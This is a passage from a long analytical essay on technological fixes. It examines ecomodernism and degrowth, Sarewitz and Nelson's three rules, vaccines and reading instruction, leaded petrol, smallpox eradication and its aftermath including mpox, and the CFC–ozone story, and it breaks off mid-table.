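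Degrowth would make that target easier to reach, but technology would still have to improve far faster than it usually does. If an economy grows by 3 percent a year, emissions per unit of output must fall by about 11 to 13 percent a year. With no growth they must fall by 8 to 10 percent, and if the economy shrinks by 3 percent a year, by about 5 to 7 percent. This supports the claim of Asafu-Adjaye and colleagues that even drastic limits on consumption would not be enough, but it also shows how much their case relies on breakthroughs that may not come.

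The second doubt is whether reducing one harm reduces the total. A country can cut one kind of harm while another grows, or move its dirty industries abroad. The Manifesto's own figures on nitrogen and wildlife show that success with one harm doesn't extend to the rest. Ecomodernists can reasonably reply that each harm needs its own fix, but then the forecast that total human impact will fall depends on all of those fixes working.

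In the same interview, Nordhaus also replies that economic growth is the main reason population growth is slowing, and that voters have shown they will not give up income now to avoid losses decades away. The second reply is about what people will accept rather than what would work, so it does not refute the arithmetic behind the degrowth argument. Resilience's *Rejecting the rejection of degrowth* (2026) argues that Ezra Klein and Derek Thompson's book *Abundance* dismisses degrowth without engaging with its ideas.

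### A message that pollsters designed

Kallis and Bliss trace ecomodernism to the early 2000s, when Nordhaus, who had worked in opinion research, and Shellenberger, who had worked in public relations, concluded that talk of limits was losing American voters. They designed a programme around jobs and growth, with a 300-billion-dollar investment in clean energy, and tested it on working-class focus groups in Pennsylvania. After the Obama administration tried something similar with disappointing results, Nordhaus and Shellenberger put more weight on nuclear power. Kallis and Bliss argue that this changed the fix without requiring any change to the vision.

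They found no public evidence that nuclear or farming companies had paid for any of this, and Nordhaus told them that evidence had changed his views. A message can be both popular and true. The origins of this one are a reason to check its figures, and some of the figures are accurate.

A more serious problem is that ecomodernists are hard to prove wrong. If one technology disappoints, they can place their hopes in the next, just as a follower of Ellul can always predict a harm that has not yet appeared. Their main forecast is that total human impact "can peak and decline this century". Because this is only a claim about what can happen, even an impact that was still rising in 2100 would not strictly refute it.

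## The view that success depends on the kind of problem

Ellul and the ecomodernists both generalise about technology. Daniel Sarewitz, who studies science policy at Arizona State University, and the economist Richard Nelson took a position between them. They argued that technological fixes suit some problems and not others, and that policymakers can often tell which before they pay for the research.

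In 1977, Nelson wrote a book about why a country that had landed people on the moon could not solve the problems of its ghettos, a question Americans had been asking since the late 1960s. He and Sarewitz gave their answer in The New York Times' *Knowledge Is Power Only if You Know How to Use It* (2007). They think success depends on know-how, the ability to put knowledge to work. Some know-how has what they call a "go", a core of reliable action that people can standardise and improve.

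### Vaccination and reading

Sarewitz and Nelson compared vaccinating children against measles with teaching them to read. Teaching reading was once the more dependable practice. A seventeenth-century Massachusetts law required families to do it at home, so people evidently thought they knew how. In the next century, when Cotton Mather promoted smallpox inoculation in Boston, most of the town's doctors rejected it.

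Measles vaccination protects almost every child who receives it, but many children who have reading lessons never learn to read well. Experts still disagree about how to teach reading. In the 1800s Horace Mann, the first education secretary of Massachusetts, wanted children to learn whole words before the sounds of letters, while the textbook writer Noah Webster preferred phonics, which teaches the sounds. Ravitch (2023) reports in *Literacy experts there is no science of reading* that the argument was still going on when New York City told all its elementary schools to use phonics.

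In 2000 a panel convened by the US government concluded that explicit teaching of letters and sounds helps children learn to read. The government then paid for such teaching through the Reading First programme. According to Education Week's *Popular Literacy Materials Get 'Science of Reading' Overhaul. But Will Teaching Change?* (2021), some children got better at reading words, but their comprehension did not improve. Whether the programme worked therefore depends on whether reading is defined as recognising words or as understanding text.

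Critics objected that the comparison was unfair, because reading depends on nutrition, classmates and school funding, while a vaccine works almost automatically. Sarewitz replied that this was "precisely the point". This is a good reply, because he was comparing the state of know-how in the two fields, not the skill or effort of doctors and teachers.

### The three rules

In *Three rules for technological fixes*, Hill quotes three rules that Sarewitz and Nelson published in *Nature* in 2008. First, the technology must largely embody the cause-and-effect relationship between the problem and its solution. Second, people must be able to judge its effects by fairly uncontroversial criteria. Third, research is most likely to help when it improves an existing standardised technical core.

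A vaccine satisfies the cause-and-effect rule because it contains nearly everything needed to prevent the disease. In Arizona State University's *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes*, Sarewitz and Nelson point out that vaccination routinely succeeds even in America's "notoriously dysfunctional health care system". A reading method, by contrast, depends on the teacher, so the same lesson can succeed in one classroom and fail in another.

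Clear results help people who agree on little else to cooperate. Doctors, parents, insurers and vaccine manufacturers have different interests, but they can all see that vaccinated children don't get the disease. The United States had nearly 58,000 cases of polio in one year in the early 1950s and none in 2000. Some people have always opposed vaccines, but Sarewitz and Nelson thought this opposition had not stopped the long-term progress of vaccines, partly because continual improvements answered objections about safety and effectiveness.

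The technical core of vaccination is the vaccine. The first one came from folk wisdom and trial and error, without a theory of immunity, and researchers have improved on it for more than two centuries. The lecture slides *The uneven evolution of human know how* classify education as a technology with a weak core. Good teaching varies so much from case to case that rigid routines often make it worse.

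Even a fix that passes all three rules will disappoint anyone who wants people to behave differently. Pielke's *The Covid Vaccine and Learning to Love the Technological Fix* quotes Sarewitz and Nelson, who wrote that technological fixes offer no "path to moral absolution". Pielke's example is contraception, which some people see as a solution to unwanted pregnancies and others as an encouragement to immorality.

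### Air capture or clean energy?

When Sarewitz and Nelson applied their rules to climate change, they recommended research on air capture, which removes carbon dioxide from the atmosphere, over research on low-carbon energy. Air capture fits the rules in some ways. Removing a tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect on the climate wherever it is done, and engineers can measure the amount removed. Air capture would also avoid many political disputes. The University of Colorado's *Get Ready for Air Capture* predicts that the technology would make the Kyoto Protocol largely irrelevant, and calls air capture a threat to people who want climate policy to change how others live.

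The recommendation looks poor in hindsight. Solar panels and batteries have become far cheaper since 2008, while air capture still removes only a negligible share of emissions. Herman and Sovacool (2024) describe a "tangible disconnect" between what governments expect from such technologies and how they perform. RealClimate (2008) called air capture a "non-starter" while any fossil-fuel plant was still releasing its carbon. Carbon dioxide is much more concentrated in a power station's exhaust than in the open air, so capturing it there will always be more efficient.

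Air capture would also need a great deal of upkeep. Burning fossil fuels releases roughly 38 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. Even at 100 dollars a tonne, which would be cheap, removing it all would cost 3.8 trillion dollars a year for as long as the burning continued.

The fault may lie in the breadth of the category Sarewitz and Nelson assessed rather than in their rules. "Low-carbon energy" is too broad to have a technical core, but the silicon solar cell has one, and researchers had been improving it for decades. The same rules might have favoured solar cells if Sarewitz and Nelson had assessed them separately. The economist Scott Barrett would reject the search for a single winner. He argues that no one technology deployed by one government can solve climate change, because the changes have to be pervasive and global, and that governments must put a price on carbon.

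### The vaccine exception

Researchers developed Covid vaccines so quickly that technological fixes in general looked more promising. Sarewitz warned against this conclusion in *The Vaccine Exception* (*Issues in Science and Technology*, 2021), calling vaccines "an exception, not an exemplar".

Sarewitz points out that people easily agree that everyone deserves a good education, but disagree about how to provide it. With vaccination, the moral goal comes with a method that works. Masks are more like education, because how much a mask helps depends on its material, how people wear it, how close they stand and exactly how the virus travels. Sarewitz says researchers are about as uncertain how well masks work as they were a century ago, despite having much better instruments. Rules such as keeping six feet apart are based on experts' judgment rather than precise measurement.

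He also denies that the vaccines vindicated American science policy. The government paid for every phase of their development and guaranteed a market for them, so neither free markets nor scientists' curiosity alone produced them. The United States was also badly prepared for a pandemic that experts had thought inevitable, despite spending about 200 billion dollars a year on biomedical research.

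But Sarewitz overstates how exceptional vaccines are. He writes that the technology "even trumps politics", but Covid vaccination soon divided Americans by party. He also says vaccines protect people for years or decades, but protection against Covid infection faded within months. Pielke adds that success makes the benefits harder to see. People who have never met anyone with polio have to take the vaccine's value largely on trust.

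Problems that don't meet the rules can still get smaller. Death rates among hospital patients with Covid seem to have fallen before any significant new treatments were available. Sarewitz thinks nurses may deserve some of the credit, because they improvised better ways of working, such as moving drip pumps into the corridor so that they could watch more patients with less exposure to the virus.

### Do the rules predict success?

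*A formal discussion of the Sarewitz-Nelson rules* (Almudi, Fatas-Villafranca and Sanchez-Choliz, 2016) argues that the rules are neither necessary nor sufficient for technical progress. Alessandro Volta, for example, invented the electric battery without a supporting theory or a standardised core. Technical change is too unpredictable for any set of rules to guarantee success.

They still think the rules can help people choose between technologies, and propose a way to score them. Experts rate how well a technology meets each rule, from 0 to 1. If the ratings are p₁, p₂ and p₃, the version for a cautious decision-maker is

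F = ∛[g(p₁) × g(p₂) × g(p₃)], where g(p) = 3p² − 2p³

The function g keeps low ratings low until the evidence is fairly good. Synthetic dyes, rated 0.8 on every rule, score 0.90, while the natural dyes they replaced score 0.18. The authors already knew that synthetic dyes had won, so these scores are weak evidence that the method works. Among ways to store energy on a large scale, batteries did best, but they scored only 0.5 because the authors doubted that they could become big enough.

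Because g(0) is 0, the formula gives a score of zero to any technology that completely fails one rule, however well it does on the others. Volta's battery would score zero, although the paper cites it to show that the rules aren't necessary.

Vaccines are a better test because they are all the same kind of fix, yet some have failed. In the mid-1980s the US health secretary said a vaccine against HIV would be ready in two years. Three decades later, researchers were spending almost a billion dollars a year on one without success. Yaqub (2015), in *Explaining Variation in Medical Innovation*, concludes that the difficulty of developing a vaccine depends largely on whether researchers can safely experiment on people and whether they can learn from animals instead.

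They can do neither with HIV. People don't naturally clear the virus, so a faulty vaccine could infect someone for life, and there is no natural immunity for a vaccine to imitate. Chimpanzees can catch HIV but don't develop AIDS, so testing a vaccine on them can't show whether it would prevent the disease.

Yaqub then sorted HIV/AIDS and 33 other diseases by the same two criteria, in a version of the study that he revised in 2017.

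| Safe to learn in people? | Good animal model? | Diseases | Examples | Vaccines by 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 5 | Influenza, typhoid | All but one |
| Yes | No | 6 | Measles, mumps | All |
| No | Yes | 13 | Polio, rabies | Most |
| No | No | 10 | AIDS, malaria | None or poor ones |

Later events partly support this pattern. Ebola had no licensed vaccine in 2017, but Yaqub put it in the group with good animal models, and regulators approved a vaccine two years later. Malaria is in the hardest group. The World Health Organization now recommends two malaria vaccines, but both need several doses and give only partial protection.

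His classification is open to question, however. He counts measles as safe enough to study in people because it usually isn't life-threatening, yet Pielke says it killed more than 2.6 million people in 1963. It's also easier to recognise a good animal model after it has led to a vaccine.

If Yaqub is right, the three rules are too coarse to predict which vaccines will work. In the 1980s an HIV vaccine seemed to satisfy all three. It would have acted directly on the cause, its results would have been clear, and it would have built on two centuries of vaccine work. But researchers could not use the established methods, because whole-virus vaccines, weakened or killed, were too dangerous to try with HIV. They turned to fragments of the virus, which are safer but less likely to produce immunity.

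In Yaqub's account, a problem can also become easier. Monkeys don't normally catch polio, but researchers found they could infect monkeys by injecting the virus into their brains, which made it possible to test vaccines on them. Polio, diphtheria and yellow fever all moved out of the hardest group when researchers developed better animal models, and vaccines for each followed. For HIV, researchers made faster progress with drugs than with vaccines, because desperately ill patients would accept side effects that healthy people would not. The drugs let patients live normally, but only if they keep taking them.

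### One technology at three levels

Even a vaccine that works perfectly can have effects far outside medicine. In *The Techno-Human Condition*, Sarewitz and the engineer Braden Allenby distinguish three levels at which people can judge a technology. They summarise the idea in an article published soon after the Fukushima nuclear disaster, *We've made a world we cannot control* (Allenby and Sarewitz, 2011).

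At Level I, a technology is a device performing its function, such as a nuclear reactor producing electricity. Level II is the system around the device. The reactor feeds a grid linked to manufacturing, transport and communication networks. Level III is the wider world that the technology changes and that also acts on the technology. For nuclear power, this includes moving tectonic plates, fear of climate change and the demand for higher living standards.

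An aeroplane is safe and reliable at Level I. At Level II passengers meet security queues, overbooking and lost bags, as a Colby College blog on the book points out. At Level III aeroplanes can carry a disease around the world. A vaccine protects a child at Level I, but at Level III vaccines change life expectancy and population growth.

Allenby and Sarewitz think optimists neglect such wider effects, while pessimists forget that technologies are popular because they work. This describes the argument over vaccines and overpopulation well. Ellul was talking about Level III, so showing that the vaccines prevented disease was not enough to answer him.

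They also argue that nobody can ever fully understand Level III, and that this ignorance is not a "problem" with a "solution". That is probably true of the world as a whole, but people can still learn about particular effects, as demographers did with population growth.

### Leaded petrol passes the rules

Engine knock is a rattle heard when fuel in a cylinder explodes at the wrong moment, which wastes power and sometimes damages the engine. Adding a small amount of a lead compound to petrol prevents it.

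Leaded petrol arguably satisfies all three rules. The additive acted on the cause of knock in any ordinary petrol engine, whoever was driving. Engineers could hear and measure the improvement, so there was little to argue about. The petrol engine and its fuel were an established technical core that researchers were already improving. The fix worked, but it spread lead, which damages children's brains.

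The rule that people must be able to judge a fix's effects doesn't clearly cover the poisoning, because Sarewitz and Nelson explain it in terms of benefits, which must be obvious to everyone. If the rule also covered every possible harm, nobody could apply it until the harms had appeared, and it would be no use for choosing research. Limiting the rules to social problems would exclude knock, which is an engineering problem, but it wouldn't help much because a cure for a social problem can be poisonous too.

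The rules predict whether a fix will work, not whether it will cause a new problem. They may even favour fixes whose hidden harms spread widely, because a product that works everywhere and has obvious benefits will sell quickly, and any poison in it will reach many people.

Brookings' *Can We Design A Good Technical Fix?* recommends studying a technology's unwanted effects before relying on it, and involving the people who will live with those effects. Its example is a cheap water filter containing nanoparticles. When people throw the filters away, the nanoparticles could make the waste far more toxic. Leaded petrol should have failed such a check, because doctors already knew lead was poisonous. A new substance would be harder to judge, since researchers can only test for the harms they think of.

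## Did the problem stay solved? Smallpox

Harms that nobody thought to test for tend to show up over time, and the smallpox vaccine has been around longer than almost any other fix. Doctors began using it in 1796, and the disease has been gone for nearly fifty years.

Smallpox was a viral disease that covered its victims in deep, pus-filled sores. The usual form, *variola major*, killed between 5 and 25 percent of the people who caught it and left many survivors blind or disfigured. London alone has recorded more than 320,000 smallpox deaths since 1664 (Krylova and Earn, 2020, *Patterns of smallpox mortality in London, England, over three centuries*). Nobody knows the worldwide toll. Estimates for the twentieth century range from 300 million deaths (Asher, 2026, *6 forgotten smallpox samples have been found in a US lab*) to 400 million (Meyer, Ehmann and Smith, 2020, *Smallpox in the Post-Eradication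 Era*) to more than half a billion (Small, 2011, *Smallpox*).

Before the vaccine, many Europeans in the eighteenth century used variolation, a method from India and China of deliberately infecting a healthy person through a scratch with material from a patient's sores. This usually caused a milder illness, but a fair number of people developed full smallpox. Edward Jenner's vaccine used a related virus, probably cowpox, and gave the same protection with much less risk. It was also cheaper than variolation, contrary to Ellul's claim that each remedy in a chain of fixes costs more than the last.

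### From Jenner to the last case

Jenner wrote in 1801 that vaccination must lead to "the annihilation of the Small Pox". This probably took much longer than he expected. According to Miller, Barrett and Henderson's *Control and Eradication*, the head of the World Health Organization (WHO) proposed eradication in 1953, but several countries objected that it wasn't feasible. WHO tried to eradicate malaria instead, mainly by spraying houses with DDT, and spent more than $2 billion without success.

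In 1959 WHO's governing assembly adopted a Soviet proposal to eradicate smallpox, but provided little money for it. About thirty countries stopped the disease over the next seven years, but it persisted in Brazil, Indonesia, the Indian subcontinent and most of sub-Saharan Africa. According to *Donald Ainslie (D. A.) Henderson, MD, MPH (1928–2016) Smallpox Eradication* (2017), an obituary of the campaign's director, 10 to 15 million people still caught smallpox in 1967, and health authorities heard about fewer than one case in twenty.

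An intensified programme began that year with an annual budget of $2.4 million, which the assembly had approved by a very narrow margin. *Remarkable solutions to impossible problems* (Cohen, 2019) reports that WHO's director-general wanted an American to run it so that the Americans would get the blame when it failed. The job went to D. A. Henderson, an epidemiologist at what is now the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC).

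The last person to catch smallpox naturally was Ali Maow Maalin, in the Somali port of Merca. Breman (2021), in *Smallpox Eradication*, dates the case to 26 October 1977, so the campaign missed its ten-year target by less than a year. WHO declared the disease eradicated on 8 May 1980.

### Better vaccine, simpler needle

For a long time, much of the vaccine didn't work because the liquid form spoiled in the heat. In West and Central Africa, it often failed in more than half of the people who received it. Breman, who worked on the campaign there, writes that epidemics continued even after teams had given more vaccinations than there were people in the census.

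Freeze-drying solved this problem by turning the vaccine into a powder that could travel without refrigeration. Vaccinators mixed it with liquid when they arrived. But when WHO began testing batches from around the world, fewer than a tenth were good enough. WHO's experts wrote simple production manuals, and laboratories in Canada and the Netherlands checked the results. The share of batches that met the standard rose from 31 percent in 1967 to 96 percent in 1976.

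The bifurcated needle, which Benjamin Rubin of Wyeth Laboratories developed from a sewing-machine needle, made the vaccine easier to give. When a vaccinator dips it into the bottle, a drop of vaccine stays between its two prongs. The needle used much less vaccine than older methods, almost anyone could learn to use it in a few minutes, and more than 95 percent of vaccinations with it succeeded. It replaced a pedal-powered injector that worked well for large crowds but needed spare parts and a lot of maintenance. Technical progress made this job simpler, which is not what one would expect from Ellul's account.

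### Why 95 percent was not enough

WHO originally asked every country to vaccinate at least 80 percent of its people. The reasoning behind such targets is simple. Epidemiologists use R0 for the average number of people one patient infects when nobody is immune. If a fraction p of the population is immune and everyone mixes evenly, each patient infects only R0 × (1 − p) others. The disease dies out if this number is below 1, which means that

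p > 1 − 1/R0

This level of immunity is called the herd immunity threshold. If R0 is 5, the threshold is 1 − 1/5, or 80 percent. At that level, four of the five people a patient would have infected are immune, so each patient infects one person and the outbreak continues. At any higher level, it shrinks. Cohen gives an R0 of about 3.5 to 6 for smallpox, which puts the threshold between 71 and 83 percent. Measles has an R0 of about 12 and a threshold of 92 percent.

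Central Java recorded more than 1,700 smallpox cases in 1969, even though a survey that year found that more than 95 percent of its 23 million people had been vaccinated. At that coverage, and with an R0 of 5, each patient should have infected only 0.25 people on average (5 × 0.05), and every outbreak should have died out quickly.

Nearly all the patients were among the 5 percent whom the vaccinators had missed, so the vaccine was working. Smallpox probably kept spreading because people don't mix evenly. Five percent of 23 million is more than a million people, and many of them probably lived near one another. In a village where only half the people are immune, each patient infects 2.5 others, so the outbreak grows even if average immunity across the province is high.

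WHO's experts responded by asking for 100 percent coverage, which people in the field thought was impossible. Vaccinators who needed high totals vaccinated schoolchildren repeatedly because they were easy to reach, and kept missing the same people.

William Foege, a medical missionary in eastern Nigeria, found a better method in the late 1960s because he was short of vaccine. Other missionaries told him about outbreaks by short-wave radio, and he vaccinated only the affected villages and perhaps one or two others in frequent contact with them. Smallpox seemed to disappear from the region. Civil war then forced Foege to leave for more than a year, and when he came back the disease was still gone.

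This method became known as surveillance-containment. Health workers looked for cases, isolated the patients and vaccinated the people around them. This raised p in the few places where the virus was spreading, instead of trying to raise it everywhere.

Eradicating smallpox required an enormous search. India had more than 150,000 people looking for the disease at one point, and paid 100 rupees to anyone who reported an unknown outbreak. The search turned up so many cases that the health minister wanted to return to mass vaccination. Small describes how a young health officer changed the minister's mind by pointing out that when a house is on fire, you pour water on that house and not on the rest of the neighbourhood.

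Henderson thought that success depended on "perhaps 10% technical skill and 90% organization and leadership". This complicates Sarewitz and Nelson's claim that a vaccine contains nearly everything needed to prevent a disease. The claim is true for a person who gets vaccinated, but a better vaccine would not have helped anyone find the missing million in Central Java. Henderson's remark is consistent with Ellul's view, because Ellul regarded organisation as technique too.

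Some of that organisation was brutal. An epidemiologist who worked in Bangladesh recalled that vaccinators broke down locked doors and chased people who ran away. The fix caused this harm, and a count of deaths would miss it, but it ended with the campaign.

### Why smallpox and not polio?

Smallpox is still the only human disease ever eradicated. *The Role of Research in Viral Disease Eradication and Elimination Programs* (Breman, de Quadros and colleagues, 2011) compares it with three other diseases and shows that it was an unusually good target.

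| | Smallpox | Polio | Measles | Malaria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infections that cause recognisable illness | All | Under 1% | Nearly all | Often few |
| How easily it spreads | Low to moderate | High | Very high | Varies |
| Immunity after one infection | Yes | Only to the same type | Yes | No |
| Animal reservoir | None | None | None | Only for one rare species |

The smallpox virus infected only people, so it could not return from animals, as yellow fever did in the Americas in the early 1930s after it seemed to have disappeared. It also never stayed dormant in people who had recovered. Every patient developed a rash that even schoolchildren could recognise, so searchers could find outbreaks without a laboratory.

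The vaccine also had unusual advantages. A single dose protected people for at least five to ten years, and a sore on the arm showed whether it had worked. The virus changed slowly, and no vaccine-resistant strain arose.

Polio shows how much these features matter. For every person the virus paralyses, about 150 others catch it without being paralysed, so most infections go unnoticed. In 2004 health workers in Sudan discovered that one type had been circulating there undetected for more than three years. The most convenient polio vaccine also contains a live virus, which occasionally reverts to a dangerous form and causes outbreaks. WHO set out in 1988 to eradicate polio by 2000, but the work is still unfinished.

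### Paying once instead of every year

By the 1960s the United States had no smallpox, but it was still paying to keep the disease out. In 1968 this cost about $150 million, according to Miller and colleagues. Vaccination accounted for $93 million, work lost because of vaccination and its side effects for $42 million, and checks on international traffic for most of the rest. The vaccine also killed a few Americans each year. The spending and the deaths would have continued for as long as smallpox existed anywhere.

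Eradication made it possible to stop vaccinating against smallpox. Frank Fenner and colleagues, who wrote the standard history of the campaign, estimated the worldwide costs and savings.

| | Millions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Campaign costs paid by countries that still had smallpox | 200 |
| Campaign costs paid from international funds | 98 |
| **Total cost, paid once** | **298** |
| Savings in developing countries | 1,070 |
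| Savings in industrial countries | 350 |
| **Total savings, every year** | **1,420** |

On these figures, the campaign paid for itself in about eleven weeks, and the savings continue indefinitely. To compare endless savings with a one-time cost, economists discount future money. A saving of B dollars a year forever is worth B/d today, where d is the discount rate. At 3 percent, 1,420 million dollars a year is worth about 47 billion dollars, or 159 times the total cost, which is the ratio Miller and colleagues report. Counting only international spending as the cost, they report a ratio of 483 to 1.

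These numbers are less certain than they look. Fenner and colleagues estimated the savings for all developing countries by scaling up a figure of 722 million dollars a year for India. Another study put India's benefit at only 150 million. With that figure, the ratio falls from 159 to about 64, which would still be an excellent investment.

*Optimal Disease Eradication*, by the economist Scott Barrett and Michael Hoel (2007), concludes more generally that when eradication is feasible, the best policy is either to eradicate the disease or to vaccinate at a low rate. A permanently high rate is never best, because the last few people are the hardest to reach, and a country that stops just short of eradication has to pay the high cost of vaccinating at that rate every year.

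Eradicating smallpox was a bargain, but governments did not compete to fund it. *The Smallpox Eradication Game* (Barrett, 2007) finds that raising the money was hard and that success was not inevitable. Eradication fails if even one country keeps the disease, so rich countries had to help poor ones for their own sake. The United States spent $15 million on clearing smallpox from West and Central Africa, about as much as it spent every 39 days protecting itself at home.

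### The virus in the freezer

Some of the virus survived after the disease ended. In 1978 Janet Parker, a photographer at Birmingham University's medical school, caught smallpox and died. A laboratory in the same building was working with the virus. Nobody is known to have caught smallpox since.

Most laboratories later destroyed their samples or gave them up, and two official collections remain, at the CDC in Atlanta and the VECTOR institute in Siberia. Kreeger, in *Smallpox Extermination Proposal Stirs Scientists*, reports that a WHO committee unanimously concluded in the 1990s that the danger of an accident or an attack outweighed the virus's value for research. In 1996 the WHO's assembly resolved that both collections should be destroyed in 1999, but both still exist.

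Supporters of keeping the virus say it helps researchers develop tests, drugs and safer vaccines. That case has weakened as the research has succeeded. The People's Health Movement (PHM), which campaigns for the virus to be destroyed, cites a 2019 conclusion by WHO's advisers that live virus was not needed to develop safer vaccines, beyond the studies already approved.

The collections need continuing upkeep. A WHO committee oversees all research on the live virus, and inspectors visit each laboratory regularly. WHO's *Biosafety inspection reports* record visits to VECTOR in November 2025 and to the CDC in April and May 2026. The inspectors found nothing at the CDC that needed immediate correction, but WHO (2026) asked for a plan for further improvements. But inspectors can check only the virus stocks they know about. Asher reports that six forgotten samples turned up in another American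 laboratory, and there may be more elsewhere.

The Soviet Union posed a worse threat. It had proposed eradication and donated much of the vaccine, but after the disease was gone it set out to produce 50 to 100 tons of smallpox virus a year as a weapon. The eradication campaign made this weapon more dangerous, though it didn't cause the programme. Countries stopped vaccinating because smallpox had disappeared, so billions of people now have no immunity.

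Some governments have prepared for this. The United States ordered about 30 million doses of a safer vaccine for its national stockpile, along with 2 million courses of tecovirimat, which Meyer and colleagues call the first drug licensed against an extinct disease. These supplies cost money and eventually expire, so they also require upkeep. Miller and colleagues accept that stockpiles reduce the gain from eradication but still consider the economics favourable.

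Destroying the last samples would no longer remove the danger completely. Meyer and colleagues warn that advances in synthetic biology have made it possible to recreate the virus. This weakens the case for destroying the samples somewhat, although doing so would still prevent an accident like the one in Birmingham. Because the virus could be recreated, some vaccine will have to be kept indefinitely, even if the samples are destroyed.

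### Mpox

Mpox, formerly called monkeypox, is a disease related to smallpox that people can catch from animals. Doctors in what is now the Democratic Republic of Congo first recognised it in humans in the early 1970s, while checking that smallpox was gone. The smallpox vaccine protects against both diseases, so routine vaccination had unintentionally limited mpox too. Breman notes that this immunity has waned since vaccination stopped.

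Researchers considered this risk. They studied mpox during and after the campaign and concluded that it did not spread easily between people. As late as 2011, Breman and colleagues described it as only a small threat. It has since spread around the world.

WHO's *Global initiative launched to improve access to mpox vaccines* (2026) counts 190,683 confirmed mpox cases and 529 deaths in 145 countries and territories between January 2022 and July 2026. WHO declared a global emergency in August 2024 and ended it in September 2025, but the disease continues to spread. allAfrica (2026) reports 1,153 confirmed cases, most of them in Madagascar, and seven deaths in eleven African countries during six weeks of July and August. WHO also reports that a newer variant, clade Ib, has begun to spread locally outside Africa, in countries including Italy, Spain and the United States.

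Mpox cases in the Americas have risen quickly in recent months. PAHO's *Quarterly Regional Situation Report* (2026) gives 1,203 for the year up to the end of July. Jamaica Gleaner's *PAHO urges heightened surveillance as mpox cases rise in the Americas* (2026) gives a total of 3,269 by November, with four deaths. Brazil had 1,325 of the cases. Of the people in the region who died of mpox and whose HIV status was known, 97 percent had HIV.

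Waning immunity can't be the only cause of this growth. The virus now spreads largely through sexual contact among men, and some people catch it despite vaccination. In Europe, about a fifth of recent patients whose vaccination status was known had received two doses, according to ECDC's *Surveillance of mpox in the European Union/European Economic Area (EU/EEA)* (2026). Nobody seems to have estimated how many cases there would have been if routine smallpox vaccination had continued.

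Health agencies have responded with another technical fix, as Ellul would have predicted. In August 2026 they launched a global stockpile of mpox vaccine. But they are offering it to people at high risk and in places with outbreaks, which takes far less work than vaccinating the whole world against smallpox.

### How large are the successor problems?

The virus collections are left over from the old problem, since the virus existed long before the vaccine. But the world's lack of immunity is a result of the fix, because countries stopped vaccinating once smallpox was eradicated. The growth of mpox is a successor problem to the extent that this lack of immunity caused it.

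Mpox has killed far fewer people than smallpox did. The 529 confirmed deaths come to about 115 a year. In 1967 at least 10 million people caught smallpox. Even if all of them had caught the mildest form, which killed about 1 percent, 100,000 people would have died that year. Many had the severe form, so the true figure was much higher. Official counts miss some mpox deaths, but they would have to miss more than 99 percent for mpox to match even this low estimate for smallpox. Leaving aside population growth, which Ellul blamed on vaccines in general, r in the earlier model is well below 0.01 so far.

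The chance of a deliberate release is harder to measure. If a tenth of the 10 million people who had smallpox in 1967 died, and the disease would have kept killing 1 million people a year without the campaign, eradication has saved about 49 million lives since 1977. Better control might have reduced the deaths anyway, so the real number could be smaller, but a release would probably have to kill tens of millions of people to cancel out the gain. That seems unlikely, because smallpox spreads slowly enough for health workers to contain it by vaccinating the people around each patient, and they now have a drug as well.

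Smallpox eradication is a success with limits, and the upkeep it still requires is much smaller than the vaccination it replaced. The hidden side effects that worried Ellul become less likely with each decade that passes without harm. But the risk of an attack doesn't shrink with time, because every year fewer people are immune and the technology for making viruses improves.

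## Did the substitute bring new harm? CFCs and the ozone layer

Unlike smallpox, CFCs (chlorofluorocarbons) had to be replaced, because people still wanted refrigerators and air conditioning after governments decided to end CFC production. Manufacturers have since moved through three more families of chemicals, and each has caused some kind of problem. The ozone layer is recovering anyway, though more slowly than scientists expected twenty years ago.

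CFCs were introduced as safer refrigerants. Refrigerators in the 1920s ran on ammonia, methyl chloride or sulphur dioxide, and a leak could poison a family in its sleep. In 1928 a General Motors team under Thomas Midgley, who had earlier developed leaded petrol, produced CFC-12, which doesn't burn and is barely toxic. Manufacturers later used CFCs to propel sprays, blow foam and clean electronics.

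CFCs are safe in a kitchen because they react with almost nothing. For the same reason, nothing in the lower atmosphere destroys them, so a molecule of CFC-12 lasts about a century. The British scientist James Lovelock detected CFC-11 in the air over the Atlantic in the early 1970s. He and his colleagues wrote that the gas posed no conceivable hazard.

### How chlorine destroys ozone

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out where the gases end up. Over many years they drift into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light is strong enough to break them apart. For CFC-12 the reaction is

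CF₂Cl₂ + ultraviolet light → CF₂Cl + Cl

The loose chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from ozone (O₃), then gives it up when it meets a free oxygen atom:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine appears on both sides and cancels, so the two steps together amount to

O₃ + O → 2 O₂

The reaction destroys the ozone but leaves the chlorine atom free to react again, so chlorine acts as a catalyst. One atom can destroy tens of thousands of ozone molecules before it forms a stable compound such as hydrogen chloride. Even a modest loss of ozone matters because ozone absorbs the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and damages crops.

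Molina and Rowland's theory implied that ozone would thin slowly, mostly at high altitude. But in 1985 Joe Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that October ozone over their station at Halley had fallen by about a third since the 1960s. Nobody had predicted this, and the reactions above could not explain it, because they need free oxygen atoms, which are scarce in the lower stratosphere, where most of the ozone was disappearing.

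The explanation turned out to be the cold. In winter a ring of wind, the polar vortex, traps air over Antarctica until it is cold enough for clouds to form in the stratosphere. On the surface of the cloud particles, two stable chlorine compounds react with each other:

HCl + ClONO₂ → Cl₂ + HNO₃

When the sun returns in spring, its light splits the Cl₂ into chlorine atoms, which attack ozone and become ClO. There is now so much ClO that its molecules pair up, and sunlight breaks the pairs and frees the chlorine without any help from loose oxygen atoms:

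ClO + ClO → Cl₂O₂

Cl₂O₂ + light → 2 Cl + O₂

In August and September 1987, instruments on a research aircraft flying into the ozone hole measured the least ozone where chlorine monoxide (ClO) was highest. Governments signed the treaty to limit CFCs before the flights ended.

CFCs had been on sale for over forty years before anyone warned that they could damage the ozone layer, and for over fifty before anyone observed the ozone hole. Forty years would have been long enough to reveal the harm from DDT or from clearing forests, but not the harm from CFCs.

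### How the Montreal Protocol works

The treaty, the Montreal Protocol of 1987, at first required rich countries only to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century, but its drafters made it easy to tighten. As Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026) explains, members can add new chemicals through an amendment, which countries must ratify, or change an existing schedule through an adjustment, which takes effect automatically. By 1992 members had agreed to end CFC production in rich countries by 1996.

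| | Rich countries | Developing countries |
|---|---|---|
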